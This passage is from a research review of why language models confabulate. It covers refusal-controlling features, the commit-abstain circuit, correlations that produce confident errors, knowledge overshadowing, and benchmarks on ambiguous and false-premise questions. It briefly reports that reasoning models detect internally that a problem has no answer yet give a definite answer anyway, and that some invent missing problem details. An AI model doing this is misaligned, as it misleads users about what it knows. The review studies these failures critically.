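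The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore seems to have taught the model to say "I don't know" in response to a signal that pretraining had already produced. This fits Kang and colleagues' result, since fine-tuning can teach a model to decline selectively if it already represents familiar and unfamiliar questions differently.

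*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives a related account, in which the model declines by default and recognizing a name switches this default off. The model can then confabulate when it recognizes the name but lacks the fact. Gemma 2 2B fits this account only in part. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, whereas removing the "unknown" feature reduced them a lot, so declining in that model seems to depend more on an active signal that the name is unfamiliar.

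Either way, the signal reflects whether the model recognizes the name, which doesn't guarantee that it knows the fact the user is asking about. An entity counted as known if the model got just two of its attributes right, and the user may ask about a third. This could explain errors like GPT-4o's answer about Adam Kalai's dissertation, which gave the right university but an invented title, though nobody has traced that error inside the model.

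### The commit-abstain circuit

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked why a model answers even when its internal state contains signs that it should not. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families.

Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Nguyen and colleagues collected 17 tokens that typically begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", "Cannot" and "Unclear", and treated all others as beginning an answer. They defined the margin for a question x as

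Δ(x) = (highest logit of any answering token) − (highest logit of any declining token)

The margin Δ is the logit of the best answering token minus the logit of the best declining token. If Δ is zero or more, the model leans toward answering. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so in one example, where Δ was 3.25, the best answering token was about 26 times (e^3.25) as likely as the best declining token. The sign of Δ matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

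They used three data sets, each with answerable and unanswerable questions:

- KUQ has questions that nobody can answer, such as unsolved problems and future events.
- SQuAD 2.0 has questions about a passage that does not contain the answer.
- MuSiQue has questions that require several documents, one of which is missing.

The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions. AUROC, the probability that a random answerable question gets a higher margin than a random unanswerable one, averaged 0.811 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But on average the models still had a margin of zero or more on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 9B to 41% for Gemma 4B.

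#### Locating the components

Each layer of these models contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP sublayer, which processes the information at each token. Their outputs add up, so the margin is also a sum:

Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + …

Here vₖ is the contribution of component k, and κ is the remainder. A positive vₖ pushes the model toward answering, and a negative vₖ pushes it toward declining.

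Nguyen and colleagues picked 72 to 87 promising components in each model. They gave each component a dial between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), and adjusted the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the adjustment twice, once with added pressure to turn every dial up and once with added pressure to turn every dial down. Unimportant components followed the pressure. The researchers called components commitment-promoting if they stayed on despite the downward pressure, and abstention-promoting if they stayed off despite the upward pressure. Together, the two groups form the commit-abstain circuit, which makes up a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

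Commitment-promoting components tend to come earlier than abstention-promoting ones. At 60% of the way through the layers, they were more numerous in every model, by an average of 2.7 to 1 in the eight models that had any abstention-promoting components by then. The total contribution toward answering rose until about 80% of the way through, even on questions that the model went on to decline. It then fell sharply on those questions. On unanswerable questions that the model answered, it kept rising until about 90% and then fell too late to prevent an answer. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that early components build up a commitment to answer and that later ones often fail to reverse it.

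#### Do the labels describe what the components do?

The dial procedure sorts components by their average contribution on answerable questions minus their average contribution on unanswerable ones. Suppose a component contributes nothing on answerable questions and lowers the margin by 2 on unanswerable ones, as a detector of unanswerable questions should. The difference is +2, which counts toward labeling it commitment-promoting. Nguyen and colleagues give the opposite case, in which a component that adds 0.3 on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones is labeled abstention-promoting, even though it pushes toward answering on both.

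This may explain a result they describe as counterintuitive. Removing the commitment-promoting components switched an average of 31.7% of decisions from declining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, although it should make a model decline more often. Nine of the ten models shifted toward answering. Removing the abstention-promoting components also shifted decisions toward answering on average, with 17.1% switching to answering and 7.8% to declining, but four models shifted toward declining.

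The results of amplifying the components fit the labels better. When Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the output of the abstention-promoting components by up to three, the share of unanswerable questions that the model answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%. Doing the same to the commitment-promoting components cut the share of questions wrongly declined from 32.0% to 21.0%. The two effects are about equally strong. The abstention-promoting components looked weaker only at multiples of 10 to 1,000, when the amplified output overwhelms everything else in the model's state, and I doubt that this tells us much about normal operation.

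The models' margins also wrongly favored declining on 29% of the answerable questions, averaged over the published rates. On MuSiQue, the models declined 42% of answerable questions and answered only 10% of unanswerable ones. The more general problem is that the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions poorly. Late components that corrected too weakly would not produce this pattern of errors.

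### A policy that reads the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to use the contributions of the circuit's components to decide whether a question was answerable. On held-out questions, the network was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins. A network given the same number of components from outside the circuit was right about 69% of the time, so the choice of components mattered. A simple weighted sum of the circuit's contributions improved on the margins by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for the neural network.

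Most of the gain came from answering more of the answerable questions. The published accuracy and recall figures imply the following error rates, averaged over the ten models:

| Data set | Unanswerable but answered: own margin | Unanswerable but answered: policy | Answerable but declined: own margin | Answerable but declined: policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 35% | 8% | 24% | 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% | 39% | 25% | 12% |
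| MuSiQue | 12% | 26% | 47% | 19% |

On KUQ, the policy removed most errors of both kinds. On SQuAD 2.0, it barely reduced the number of unanswerable questions the model answered, and on MuSiQue it more than doubled that number. A stricter cutoff would prevent some of these errors, but the model would wrongly decline more questions. The policy still separates answerable from unanswerable questions better than the margin does, with an average AUROC of 0.864 on the held-out questions.

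The policy also generalized to two data sets not used in its training, HotpotQA and SelfAware. It outperformed the models' own margins in all 24 combinations of model and data set, by an average of 6.9 points. Two of the models were larger, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, and for these Nguyen and colleagues located the circuit and trained the policy anew.

### Control and knowledge

Nguyen and colleagues describe confabulation as a failure of control rather than of knowledge, meaning that the model has the information that it should decline but does not use it. The best evidence comes from KUQ, where a small network that only reads the model's internal state makes the right decision 92% of the time, against 71% for the model itself. The state therefore contains information that the model's first token does not reflect. However, the network might partly be learning to recognize unanswerable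 questions by their wording, which is often distinctive in questions about the future or unsolved problems. The evidence is weaker for SQuAD 2.0, where the network is still wrong about a quarter of the time. Either the model's state lacks the information in those cases or this method can't extract it.

Some of the responses scored as failures aren't false answers. Nguyen and colleagues describe two examples. In one, Llama 3B is asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis, and it answers that they can. The KUQ data set classes this question as unanswerable, but the answer is hardly a confabulation. In the other, Ministral 3B is given a passage reporting that many key figures in the Scottish Labour party lost their seats, and is asked whose key figures returned to parliament. It replies that Labour's did not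 return, which corrects the false premise but is still scored as a failure to decline.

None of the three data sets tests niche items. A question about STARD10 has a known answer, so a model should decline it only if the model can't answer it correctly. This judgment differs from recognizing that a passage omits something or that nobody can know the future. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly exclude wrong answers to answerable questions. Kang and colleagues' trivia questions and Ferrando and colleagues' questions about obscure players and songs are closer to niche items. In both experiments, the models could distinguish much of what they had learned from what they hadn't, and training or a direct intervention changed whether they declined to answer.

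I think "rather than" is the wrong phrase for niche questions, because this kind of false answer requires both a gap in knowledge (u) and a failure of control (a).

It is also unclear how far the circuit extends to the largest models, because Nguyen and colleagues looked for it only in open models with at most 35 billion parameters. SimpleQA results show that commercial models differ in how often they decline to answer. Differences in post-training are a likely explanation, given Kang and colleagues' results, but the companies do not publish enough about their training to check this.

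## How learned correlations produce confident errors

A model that lacks a fact but answers anyway has to guess, and patterns in the training data determine the guess. A surname, for example, can hint at a birthplace. Suppose that a surname fixes the birthplace with probability ρ, and that otherwise the birthplace is equally likely to be any of k places. The favored place can also come up by chance in the second case, so its total probability is

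ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

and every other place has a probability of (1 − ρ)/k. With k = 200 and ρ = 0.9, that gives 90.05% for the favored place and 0.05% for each of the others. A calibrated model that has learned the pattern, but knows nothing else about the person, gives the same probabilities.

The favored place is then the best available guess. For new people from the same population it is right about 90% of the time, so the correlation cuts w, the chance that a guess is wrong, from 99.5% to 10%. But the model is equally confident about the people who break the pattern, and it gets all of them wrong. Users may also ask about a group in which surname and birthplace are unrelated, as they might be among the descendants of emigrants. (A legal rule that most jurisdictions share misleads in the same way when the question concerns one that rejects it.)

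The table shows the results for k = 200. The error rates apply when the model gives its most likely answer, and the agreement column applies when it samples answers according to their probabilities.

| ρ in the training data | Confidence in the likeliest place | Two drawn answers agree | Wrong, same population | Wrong, surname and birthplace unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
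| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 10% | 99.5% |

The correlation makes the errors in the last column harder to notice, because the model is confident and keeps giving the same answer. It doesn't add errors there, since a blind guess would do no better.

### Synthetic people with predictable surnames

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, varied ρ in a set of 20,000 fictional people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the linked attributes; otherwise, their values were random. The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models on descriptions of about 10,000 of these people, with 50 differently worded texts per person, and then on 30 questions and answers about each of 5,000 people from that group. Every person appeared about equally often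 and the texts contained no errors, so neither rarity nor false training data can explain changes in the models' behavior as ρ varies.

Wang and colleagues then asked the models for the birthplaces of people in the training data and of nonexistent people, whom they created by changing a real entry's middle name. They tried five ways to tell the two sets of answers apart. Three used token probabilities, one used attention patterns, and one was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state. Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but most did badly by ρ = 0.9. As ρ rose, the models' answers about nonexistent people also matched the surname pattern more often. Detection got worse in the same way for SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing model that the researchers trained further on a mixture of web text and the synthetic profiles.

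This test counts every answer about a nonexistent person as a hallucination. That is reasonable because a nonexistent person has no birthplace, but at ρ = 0.9 the same guess would usually be right about a real stranger from the same population. The detectors failed to separate recalled answers from inferred ones, which isn't quite the same as failing to separate true answers from false ones.

Wang and colleagues also tried to teach the models to decline by adding questions about unfamiliar people with the response "I don't know". They tested the models on 5,000 known people and 5,000 unknown ones, with names drawn from the same distribution so that a model could not decline just because a name looked odd. As ρ rose, the models declined fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about known people. In a medium-sized model that the researchers examined more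 closely, nearly all of the lost accuracy on known people came from "I don't know" responses rather than false answers. That model had become worse at distinguishing the people it had read about from the people it hadn't, rather than just more willing to answer.

It is less clear why this happens. One plausible explanation is that when the surname already predicts most of the text, training puts less pressure on the model to store anything about the individual. The model would then have a weaker signal of whether it recognizes the name, and Ferrando and colleagues found that whether a model declines to answer depends on such a signal. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

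Recall and refusals declined similarly in models from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, though even the largest of these is tiny by current standards. Training a model to refuse questions about one attribute had almost no effect on whether it refused questions about the others.

A question's wording can also create the misleading pattern. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues linked the wording to the attribute the question asked about. Without this link, perplexity (a measure of how low a probability the model assigns to a text) identified the false answers almost perfectly, but its performance fell sharply as the link grew stronger. In the version with refusal training, they applied the link only to questions about unknown people, and again the models declined fewer of those questions and answered fewer of the others correctly.

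### Co-occurrence in commercial and open models

Nobody knows ρ for real training data. For their test on real models, Wang and colleagues used Wikipedia to estimate how strongly a question's subject is associated with the model's answer. They put SimpleQA questions to GPT-5, DeepSeek V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, ran each question ten times and took the most common answer. They then listed the entities in the question and the answer, and computed

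J = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention either)

This ratio is called Jaccard similarity (J). When they sorted the questions into five groups by J, the models' stated confidence rose with J, and so did the share of the ten runs that gave the same answer. They also tested the five detectors on the two smaller open models. All five detectors got worse as J increased, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the highest J.

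One example from Wang and colleagues is the question "To which academic society was computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve elected in 2020?" The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. "Computer scientist" has a J of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one. They conclude that the general association overrode the specific fact. But Adve's name also has a higher J with the wrong answer (0.0006 against 0.0002), so both associations favor the wrong answer, and only a sentence stating the fact would have helped.

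J is a questionable substitute for ρ because it also depends on how popular the two entities are. Suppose a scientist appears in 10 articles, all of which mention a society that appears in 10,000. The association from scientist to society is as strong as possible, but J is only 0.001. J can be high only when two entities appear in similar numbers of articles. A typical niche question, about an obscure person and a famous institution, will therefore tend to have a low J regardless of what the model has learned about them.

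Popularity might also explain the confidence results, because a model has read more about well-known subjects and may be more confident about them whether it is right or wrong. The reported averages also seem to include right answers, which tend to appear in the same articles as the question's subject. The detector results are better evidence because they compare right and wrong answers within each group, but Wang and colleagues did not match questions by popularity, which would have been the natural check. Their synthetic experiment does hold popularity constant, and it shows that a correlation can hide errors without differences in popularity. It is still unknown how much of the pattern in GPT-5 has the same cause.

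### What the kernel-regression theorem proves

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical account using kernel regression, which predicts a new point's label from the labels of training points, giving nearby ones more weight. Their points lie on a sphere and have labels of +1 or −1. In each "correlation" region, 99% of the labels have the same sign. Together, these regions cover a share of about ρ of the sphere. In the remaining "noisy" region, each label is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the method can only memorize the labels. The average label is therefore 0.98 or −0.98 in each correlation region and 0 in the noisy one. A detector flags a prediction f(x) as a hallucination when |f(x)| is below some threshold.

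The result depends on how the method fits the data:

- If it smooths over the training labels, its predictions approach the averages. It forgets the coin flips it saw, and it is confident throughout the correlation regions.
- If each training point affects only its immediate surroundings, the method recalls every training label and predicts 0 almost everywhere else. Detection is then trivial, but the method has learned nothing general.
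- It can also fit every training label exactly and still predict well between them, which statisticians call benign overfitting. With enough data, |f(x)| then approaches 0.98 for unseen points in the correlation regions and 0 for those in the noisy region.

The main theorem is about benign overfitting, since a language model also has to both memorize and generalize. Any threshold below 0.98 catches guesses in the noisy region but misses those in the correlation regions.

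The proof requires a smooth kernel and a sufficiently smooth target, along with either a number of dimensions that grows with the data or a kernel with an artificial sharp spike. Wang and colleagues extend the result to neural networks, including Transformers (the design behind current language models), using a known approximation for extremely wide networks. This approximation assumes that training barely changes the network's internal features, which is doubtful for real language models.

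The theorem also assumes that new points come from the same distribution as the training data, so the confident predictions it describes are right 99% of the time. The theorem shows that confidence cannot identify the 1% that are wrong, but errors become common only when users ask about cases where the correlation fails.

### When a common pattern overrides the prompt

In the surname example, the model lacks the fact, but correlations can also lead a model to ignore information the user has just supplied. In an early demonstration, McKenna, Li and colleagues (*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, 2023) asked LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B whether one sentence implies another. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas. They then replaced the first sentence with a random one about the same people or places,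 such as "George Bush resided in Texas", which doesn't imply it.

The models were about twice as likely (1.9 to 2.2 times) to wrongly say that a random sentence implied a conclusion when they had separately judged that conclusion to be true. McKenna and colleagues call this attestation bias, meaning that the model affirms a statement because its training data supports it, regardless of the prompt. In a manual check, 9.6% of the random sentences did imply the conclusion by accident, which is too few to explain much of the difference.

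Replacing the names gave more direct causal evidence. "India exports tons of rice" implies "India exports rice", and the same inference holds for any other exporter and food. Yet GPT-3.5 recognized 92.3% of valid implications with the original names, 66.5% with rare replacements and only 55.3% with common ones. The other two models also did worst with common names. Evidently, a model can reason worse about an unfamiliar statement when it contains familiar names.

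McKenna and colleagues found a second bias, toward accepting conclusions whose verbs are more common than those in the premise. This rule often works. For example, sprinting implies running, and "run" is more common than "sprint". When they replaced names with placeholders and used random premises, the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a false implication that fit the rule as one that went against it. The causal evidence is weaker for this bias than for the first, since common and rare verbs also differ in other ways. Both biases appeared in LLaMA and PaLM, which had no post-training, so they must come from pretraining.

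#### Knowledge overshadowing

*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) named a related failure, in which one condition in a question suppresses another. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model answered "Kim Jong Un" because "North Korea" had overshadowed "singer". A Qwen model gave Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, as a very famous African researcher in machine learning.

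To find the cause, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on artificial statements made of random tokens. The statements came in pairs of groups with most of their words in common. In the larger group, the shared words and one detail led to answer A. In the smaller group, the same words and a different detail led to answer B. Overshadowing occurs when the model sees the smaller group's detail and still gives A. They measured it as

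R = P(A | shared words, smaller group's detail) / P(A | shared words, larger group's detail)

They varied one quantity at a time, and R rose in proportion to the logarithm of each:

- P, the number of statements in the larger group divided by the number in the smaller one
- L, the length of the shared words plus the detail, divided by the length of the detail
- S, the size of the model

For popularity, R = α log(P/P_c), where α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. Raising P from 2:1 to 20:1 therefore adds as much to R as raising it from 5:1 to 50:1. The law can't hold for arbitrarily large P, because R would eventually imply a probability above 1. When fitted to these artificial data, the law also predicted error rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences, and its average relative error was 8%.

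The evidence that P and L both cause errors is good, because the researchers set them directly and all the training statements were true. The evidence for S is weaker, because the largest models came from different families. Zhang and colleagues argue that bigger models compress more and so blur rare distinctions. This need not contradict Calderon and colleagues' finding that bigger models encode more facts, because R covers only facts that compete for nearly the same wording.

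If the ratio is what matters, a fact doesn't have to be rare to be overshadowed. A fact that appears in a hundred thousand documents can overshadow one that appears in a thousand. Overshadowing therefore differs from the popularity effect in the Wikipedia test, which concerned how often a subject appeared in the training data at all.

An overshadowed detail can still affect a model's probabilities, though usually too little to change the answer. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's probabilities with the detail present and with it masked, then favored the answers that the detail had made more likely. On questions where the prompt contradicts what the model remembers, this raised Llama-2-7B-chat's accuracy from 8.5% to 26.8%.

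*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026) describes the same competition in terms of training counts, where a "shortcut" wins because it appears more often in the training data than the option that the prompt supports.

#### Tracing an error to a few words

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, worked backward from a false answer to the words that triggered it. The trigger is a subsequence, meaning words or tokens that appear in the prompt in a given order but not necessarily side by side. They define its association with an output as

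Ψ = log [P(output | trigger in the prompt) / P(output)]

so Ψ = log 10 means that the trigger makes the output ten times as likely. In one example, a model had to complete the name, beginning with "El", of a successful singer born in New York. It wrote Elton John, who was born in England, instead of Elvis Crespo. Adding that the singer never watched the Lion King made Elton John still likelier, because he wrote songs for the film and the association takes no account of "never".

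Sun and colleagues tested whether a trigger caused a false output by keeping the trigger and replacing the rest of the prompt with random tokens or text from other language models. They then counted how often the same output came back. When GPT-4o was asked to summarize a paper from its web address, it described a much more famous one, on the Adam optimization method. It still named the Adam paper when fragments of the address followed a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon.

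When half of the original tokens were kept, Llama-70B gave the false output again 46.5% of the time and Olmo-7B 42.5%. With triggers picked by the best competing method, the rates were 19.8% and 27.5%. These rates include any cases where the model would have given the same output without the trigger, which matters most for questions with numerical answers, where every method scored above 50%. For Olmo, whose training data is public, the rates correlated at 0.72 with how often documents containing the trigger also contained the false output. That is what one would expect if the associations came from the training data, but Sun and colleagues did not retrain the model without those documents.

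### Consistent errors and the narrow definition

Most of these errors fall outside Farquhar and colleagues' narrow definition of confabulation, because they don't vary between runs. But the surname example shows that the same lack of information about a person can produce either kind of error. At ρ = 0 the model names a different city almost every time, and at ρ = 0.9 it usually repeats the same one.

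Sun and colleagues draw a similar distinction by comparing the strongest association with the false answer to the strongest association with the true one. If the association with the false answer is much stronger, the model makes a confident error. If the two are about equal, the answer depends on the random draw. Both associations can be close to zero when a question is about something very rare or unlike the training data, and the answers then vary from run to run.

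## Ambiguous questions and questions with false premises

A model can have all the relevant facts and still give a wrong answer because of a fault in the question. Three faults are common, and a model needs something different to spot each of them:

- The question has several readings. "What is the capital of Georgia?" has one answer for the country and another for the US state, so the model must recognize that the words fit more than one thing.
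- The question omits something necessary. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog. The prescription is for 5 mg per kilogram, but the owner doesn't mention the dog's weight. The model must work out what the answer depends on and check whether the user supplied it.
- The question has a false premise. "When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" is clear and complete, but he won only one. The model must pick out the assumption and compare it with what it has learned.

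### Why models answer instead of asking back

In most written text, an answer follows a question. Conversations contain requests for clarification, but encyclopedias, quizzes and lists of frequently asked questions contain few, so a base model usually gives such requests a low probability. When a question has several readings, the probability of any particular answer is

p(answer | question) = Σ p(reading | question) × p(answer | question, reading)

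The sum is over the possible readings of the question. The model samples one answer from this mixture without indicating which reading the answer belongs to. Once the model has generated the first word of a name, the remaining words follow the same reading.

The same formula applies when a question leaves out a detail, such as the dog's weight, if the sum runs over the possible weights. A false premise works like the opening about Kalai's birthday, because the words "When did" make the model likely to answer with a date even if the event never happened.

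### One question with three readings

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, use the example "Who played Annie?" Aileen Quinn played her in the 1982 film, Alicia Morton in the 1999 film and Quvenzhané Wallis in the 2014 film. Suppose a model has learned all three names, and 50% of the people who ask mean the 2014 film, 30% the 1982 film and 20% the 1999 film. A model that always names Wallis gives half of them the wrong actress. If it draws a name with these probabilities, it matches the user's meaning only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). Listing all three actresses with their years would give every user the answer they wanted.

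If the user meant the 1999 film, the answer "Quvenzhané Wallis" is a misunderstanding rather than a confabulation, because it is correct for another film the question could refer to. "Quvenzhané Wallis, in the 2014 film" is the same misunderstanding, but the user can notice it because the answer names the film. "Quvenzhané Wallis, in the 1999 film" is a confabulation because it is false on any reading of the question.

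The distinction also applies to the question about the dog's dose. A model can safely reply that the dose is 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, or that a 20 kg dog would get 100 mg. If it only says "100 mg", it has assumed a weight without saying so, and an 8 kg dog would get two and a half times the prescribed dose. If it says that this dog weighs 20 kg, it has confabulated the missing fact. A model that gives a date for Einstein's second Nobel Prize has also confabulated, unless the user made clear that the case was imaginary.

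### How common the faults are, and how often models ask

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) found that more than half of 14,042 questions people had typed into a search engine were ambiguous. That share may be too high, because people can describe one fact in several ways. For example, the data set treats "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" as ambiguous because the answer could be a peak, a state or a country. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls a question ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true on a single reading, and reclassifies 206 questions like this one as unambiguous.

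False premises are also common. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) found them in 25% of questions from online forums where people go for information.

Early work on clarification tested whether models could recognize an ambiguous question and ask a useful one to clarify it. *CLAMBER*, by Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), has about 12,000 questions in eight categories, including words with two meanings, unclear pronouns, and missing times or places. Five models from 2022 and 2023 had to label questions as ambiguous or not. ChatGPT did best, with an average accuracy of 54%, where chance would give 50%. The smaller models called most questions ambiguous. Human raters found only about half of ChatGPT's clarifying questions helpful. On questions with a missing detail, its most common failure was asking about the wrong detail.

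*Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provides 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a clarifying question, so that developers can train and test models to ask for clarification.

Su and Cardie compared how models respond to ambiguous questions with how well they recognize them. They gave ten models 1,000 questions from Min and colleagues' data, 575 of them ambiguous. Most models answered directly more than 95% of the time. Claude models asked for clarification most often, but only on about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Yet when Su and Cardie asked the models to judge whether a question was ambiguous instead of answering it, most correctly labeled 60–80% of the ambiguous questions.

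Describing this as "knowing but not showing" probably overstates the models' ability to recognize ambiguity. A model that calls every question ambiguous would label all the ambiguous ones correctly, and most of the ten models did noticeably worse on unambiguous questions than on ambiguous ones. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, correctly labeling about 90% of the unambiguous questions but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones.

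Su and Cardie also tried adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt. This raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but the models asked for clarification even less often. The passages evidently made the questions look answerable without clarifying what the user meant. The ten models tested include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but nothing newer, so current assistants may ask for clarification more often.

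### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They gave 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 data sets, along with answerable ones to catch needless refusals. For three of the data sets, they took mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question.

Abstention here includes saying "I don't know", asking for clarification, correcting a false premise and answering each reading separately. Llama 3.1 8B judged whether each response qualified, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. The last column of the table gives recall for Llama 3.1 8B, which judged its own responses in that case.

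| Category | Fault | Data sets include | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer | KUQ, Known Unknowns | 79% |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | FalseQA, (QA)² | 53% |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | FreshQA | 95% |
| Subjective | The answer depends on one's viewpoint | MoralChoice | 73% |
| Underspecified context | The accompanying text lacks a detail | SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue, MediQ | 69% |
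| Underspecified intent | The user's meaning is unclear | SituatedQA | 82% |

Recall ranged from almost perfect on Known Unknowns, which includes questions about things like future events, to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of multiple-choice medical questions with the patient's details removed. Model size made almost no difference to recall averaged over the data sets, which was 66% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. On FreshQA, which covers changing facts, models with higher accuracy on answerable questions tended to abstain less when the answer had changed.

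#### Reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants from which their developers had made them:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from it | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, made from it | 80% | 43% |

The average drop in abstention, reported as 24%, is a drop of 24 percentage points, or about a third of the original abstention recall. Recall also fell on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training is meant to improve performance. In some cases s1.1 made up the missing part of a problem and then solved it. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 tokens to as many as 4,096 improved its accuracy, but its abstention recall stayed flat or fell.

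The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but don't tell the user.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for correct answers teach models to sound definite, but their data give this only modest support. In the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, the final stage of reinforcement learning lowered average recall by only one or two points. The models with large drops had instead learned by imitating another model's written reasoning. If nearly all of those examples ended in an answer, Kang and colleagues' account of fine-tuning would predict the drop, because a model learns from its training examples how to respond to unfamiliar questions. Nobody has tested this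 explanation on these models.

It is also unclear how general the effect is. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a recall of 66%, about the same as the ordinary assistants, and raising its reasoning effort had no consistent effect.

Two benchmarks score the quality of the response as well as whether the model noticed a problem. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) has 274 mathematical, logical and everyday problems with missing or conflicting information, and gives credit for asking, answering conditionally or abstaining. Several models did relatively well when a number was missing but struggled when the fault was in a qualifying phrase. *RPCBench* (2026) covers requests for recommendations and tests newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It separately scores detecting the faulty premise and handling it well.

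### Premises that a model can use

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added an unsupported claim to each question, whereas researchers usually make a question unanswerable by deleting something. Each question asked for a quantity that couldn't be calculated from an arithmetic word problem, and came with one of two invented premises. One question asked for a total in dollars and stated either that Jones was born in Ohio or that Jones sells each item for $3. Given the birthplace, a model replied that the problem contained no financial information. Given the price, it multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42, without mentioning that the price wasn't in the problem.

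Madiraju tested four models, the largest with 26 billion parameters, on 150 problems in each condition. When the premise concerned a person in the problem, the smallest model flagged 85% of the questions with a useless premise but only 55% of those with a usable one. The largest model flagged 91% and 79%, respectively.

These responses aren't necessarily confabulations. A user who supplies a price may want the model to use it, and Madiraju concedes that $42 is a legitimate conditional answer. He also showed only that the problem didn't support the premises, not that they were false. But when he attached invented premises to questions about a passage, models sometimes claimed that the passage stated the premise, which is a confabulation however one interprets the user's request.

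### Whether unfamiliar subjects hide the fault

Yu and colleagues write that false premises are especially common when people ask about unfamiliar topics, and Min and colleagues say the same about ambiguity. Both mean topics unfamiliar to the user, but a niche subject is often rare in the model's training data as well.

Lee and colleagues distinguish ambiguity that is visible without knowledge of the subject, as in the unfinished query "what is the", from ambiguity that only someone with the relevant knowledge can detect, as in a question about the capital of Georgia. A model that had only read about the US state would answer "Atlanta" every time, so the question would look unambiguous. A model that knows too little may also make up several different answers to a clear question, making it look ambiguous. Methods that detect ambiguity by counting different answers therefore become less reliable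 on unfamiliar subjects.

A model can sometimes tell from a question's wording that information is missing. If a question gives a dog's dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight, the model can tell that it needs the weight. But if a drug's dose depends on kidney function and the question doesn't hint at this, only a model that has learned about the drug can tell that something is missing.

*CREPE* suggests that the difficulty with false premises lies in judging whether they are true. The systems that Yu and colleagues tested were moderately good at identifying what a question assumed, but struggled to judge the assumption, largely because they had trouble finding relevant evidence. A system can use its knowledge of language to identify an assumption, but needs knowledge of the subject to judge it.

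The risk from a false premise may be greatest when a model recognizes the name in a question but lacks the fact that contradicts the premise. A less familiar subject can be safer, because Ferrando and colleagues found that an unrecognized name can itself trigger a refusal, which would protect the user from a false premise too.

There is little direct evidence on whether models abstain less often on unanswerable questions in specialist subjects. On AbstentionBench, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of grade-school arithmetic problems with the context deleted, but on only 53% of graduate-level science questions. The science questions were multiple choice, though, so the model had a list of answers to pick from. Llama abstained on 70% of the advanced mathematics questions, which were also multiple choice. OpenAI's o1, at its default setting, did slightly better on science than on advanced mathematics.

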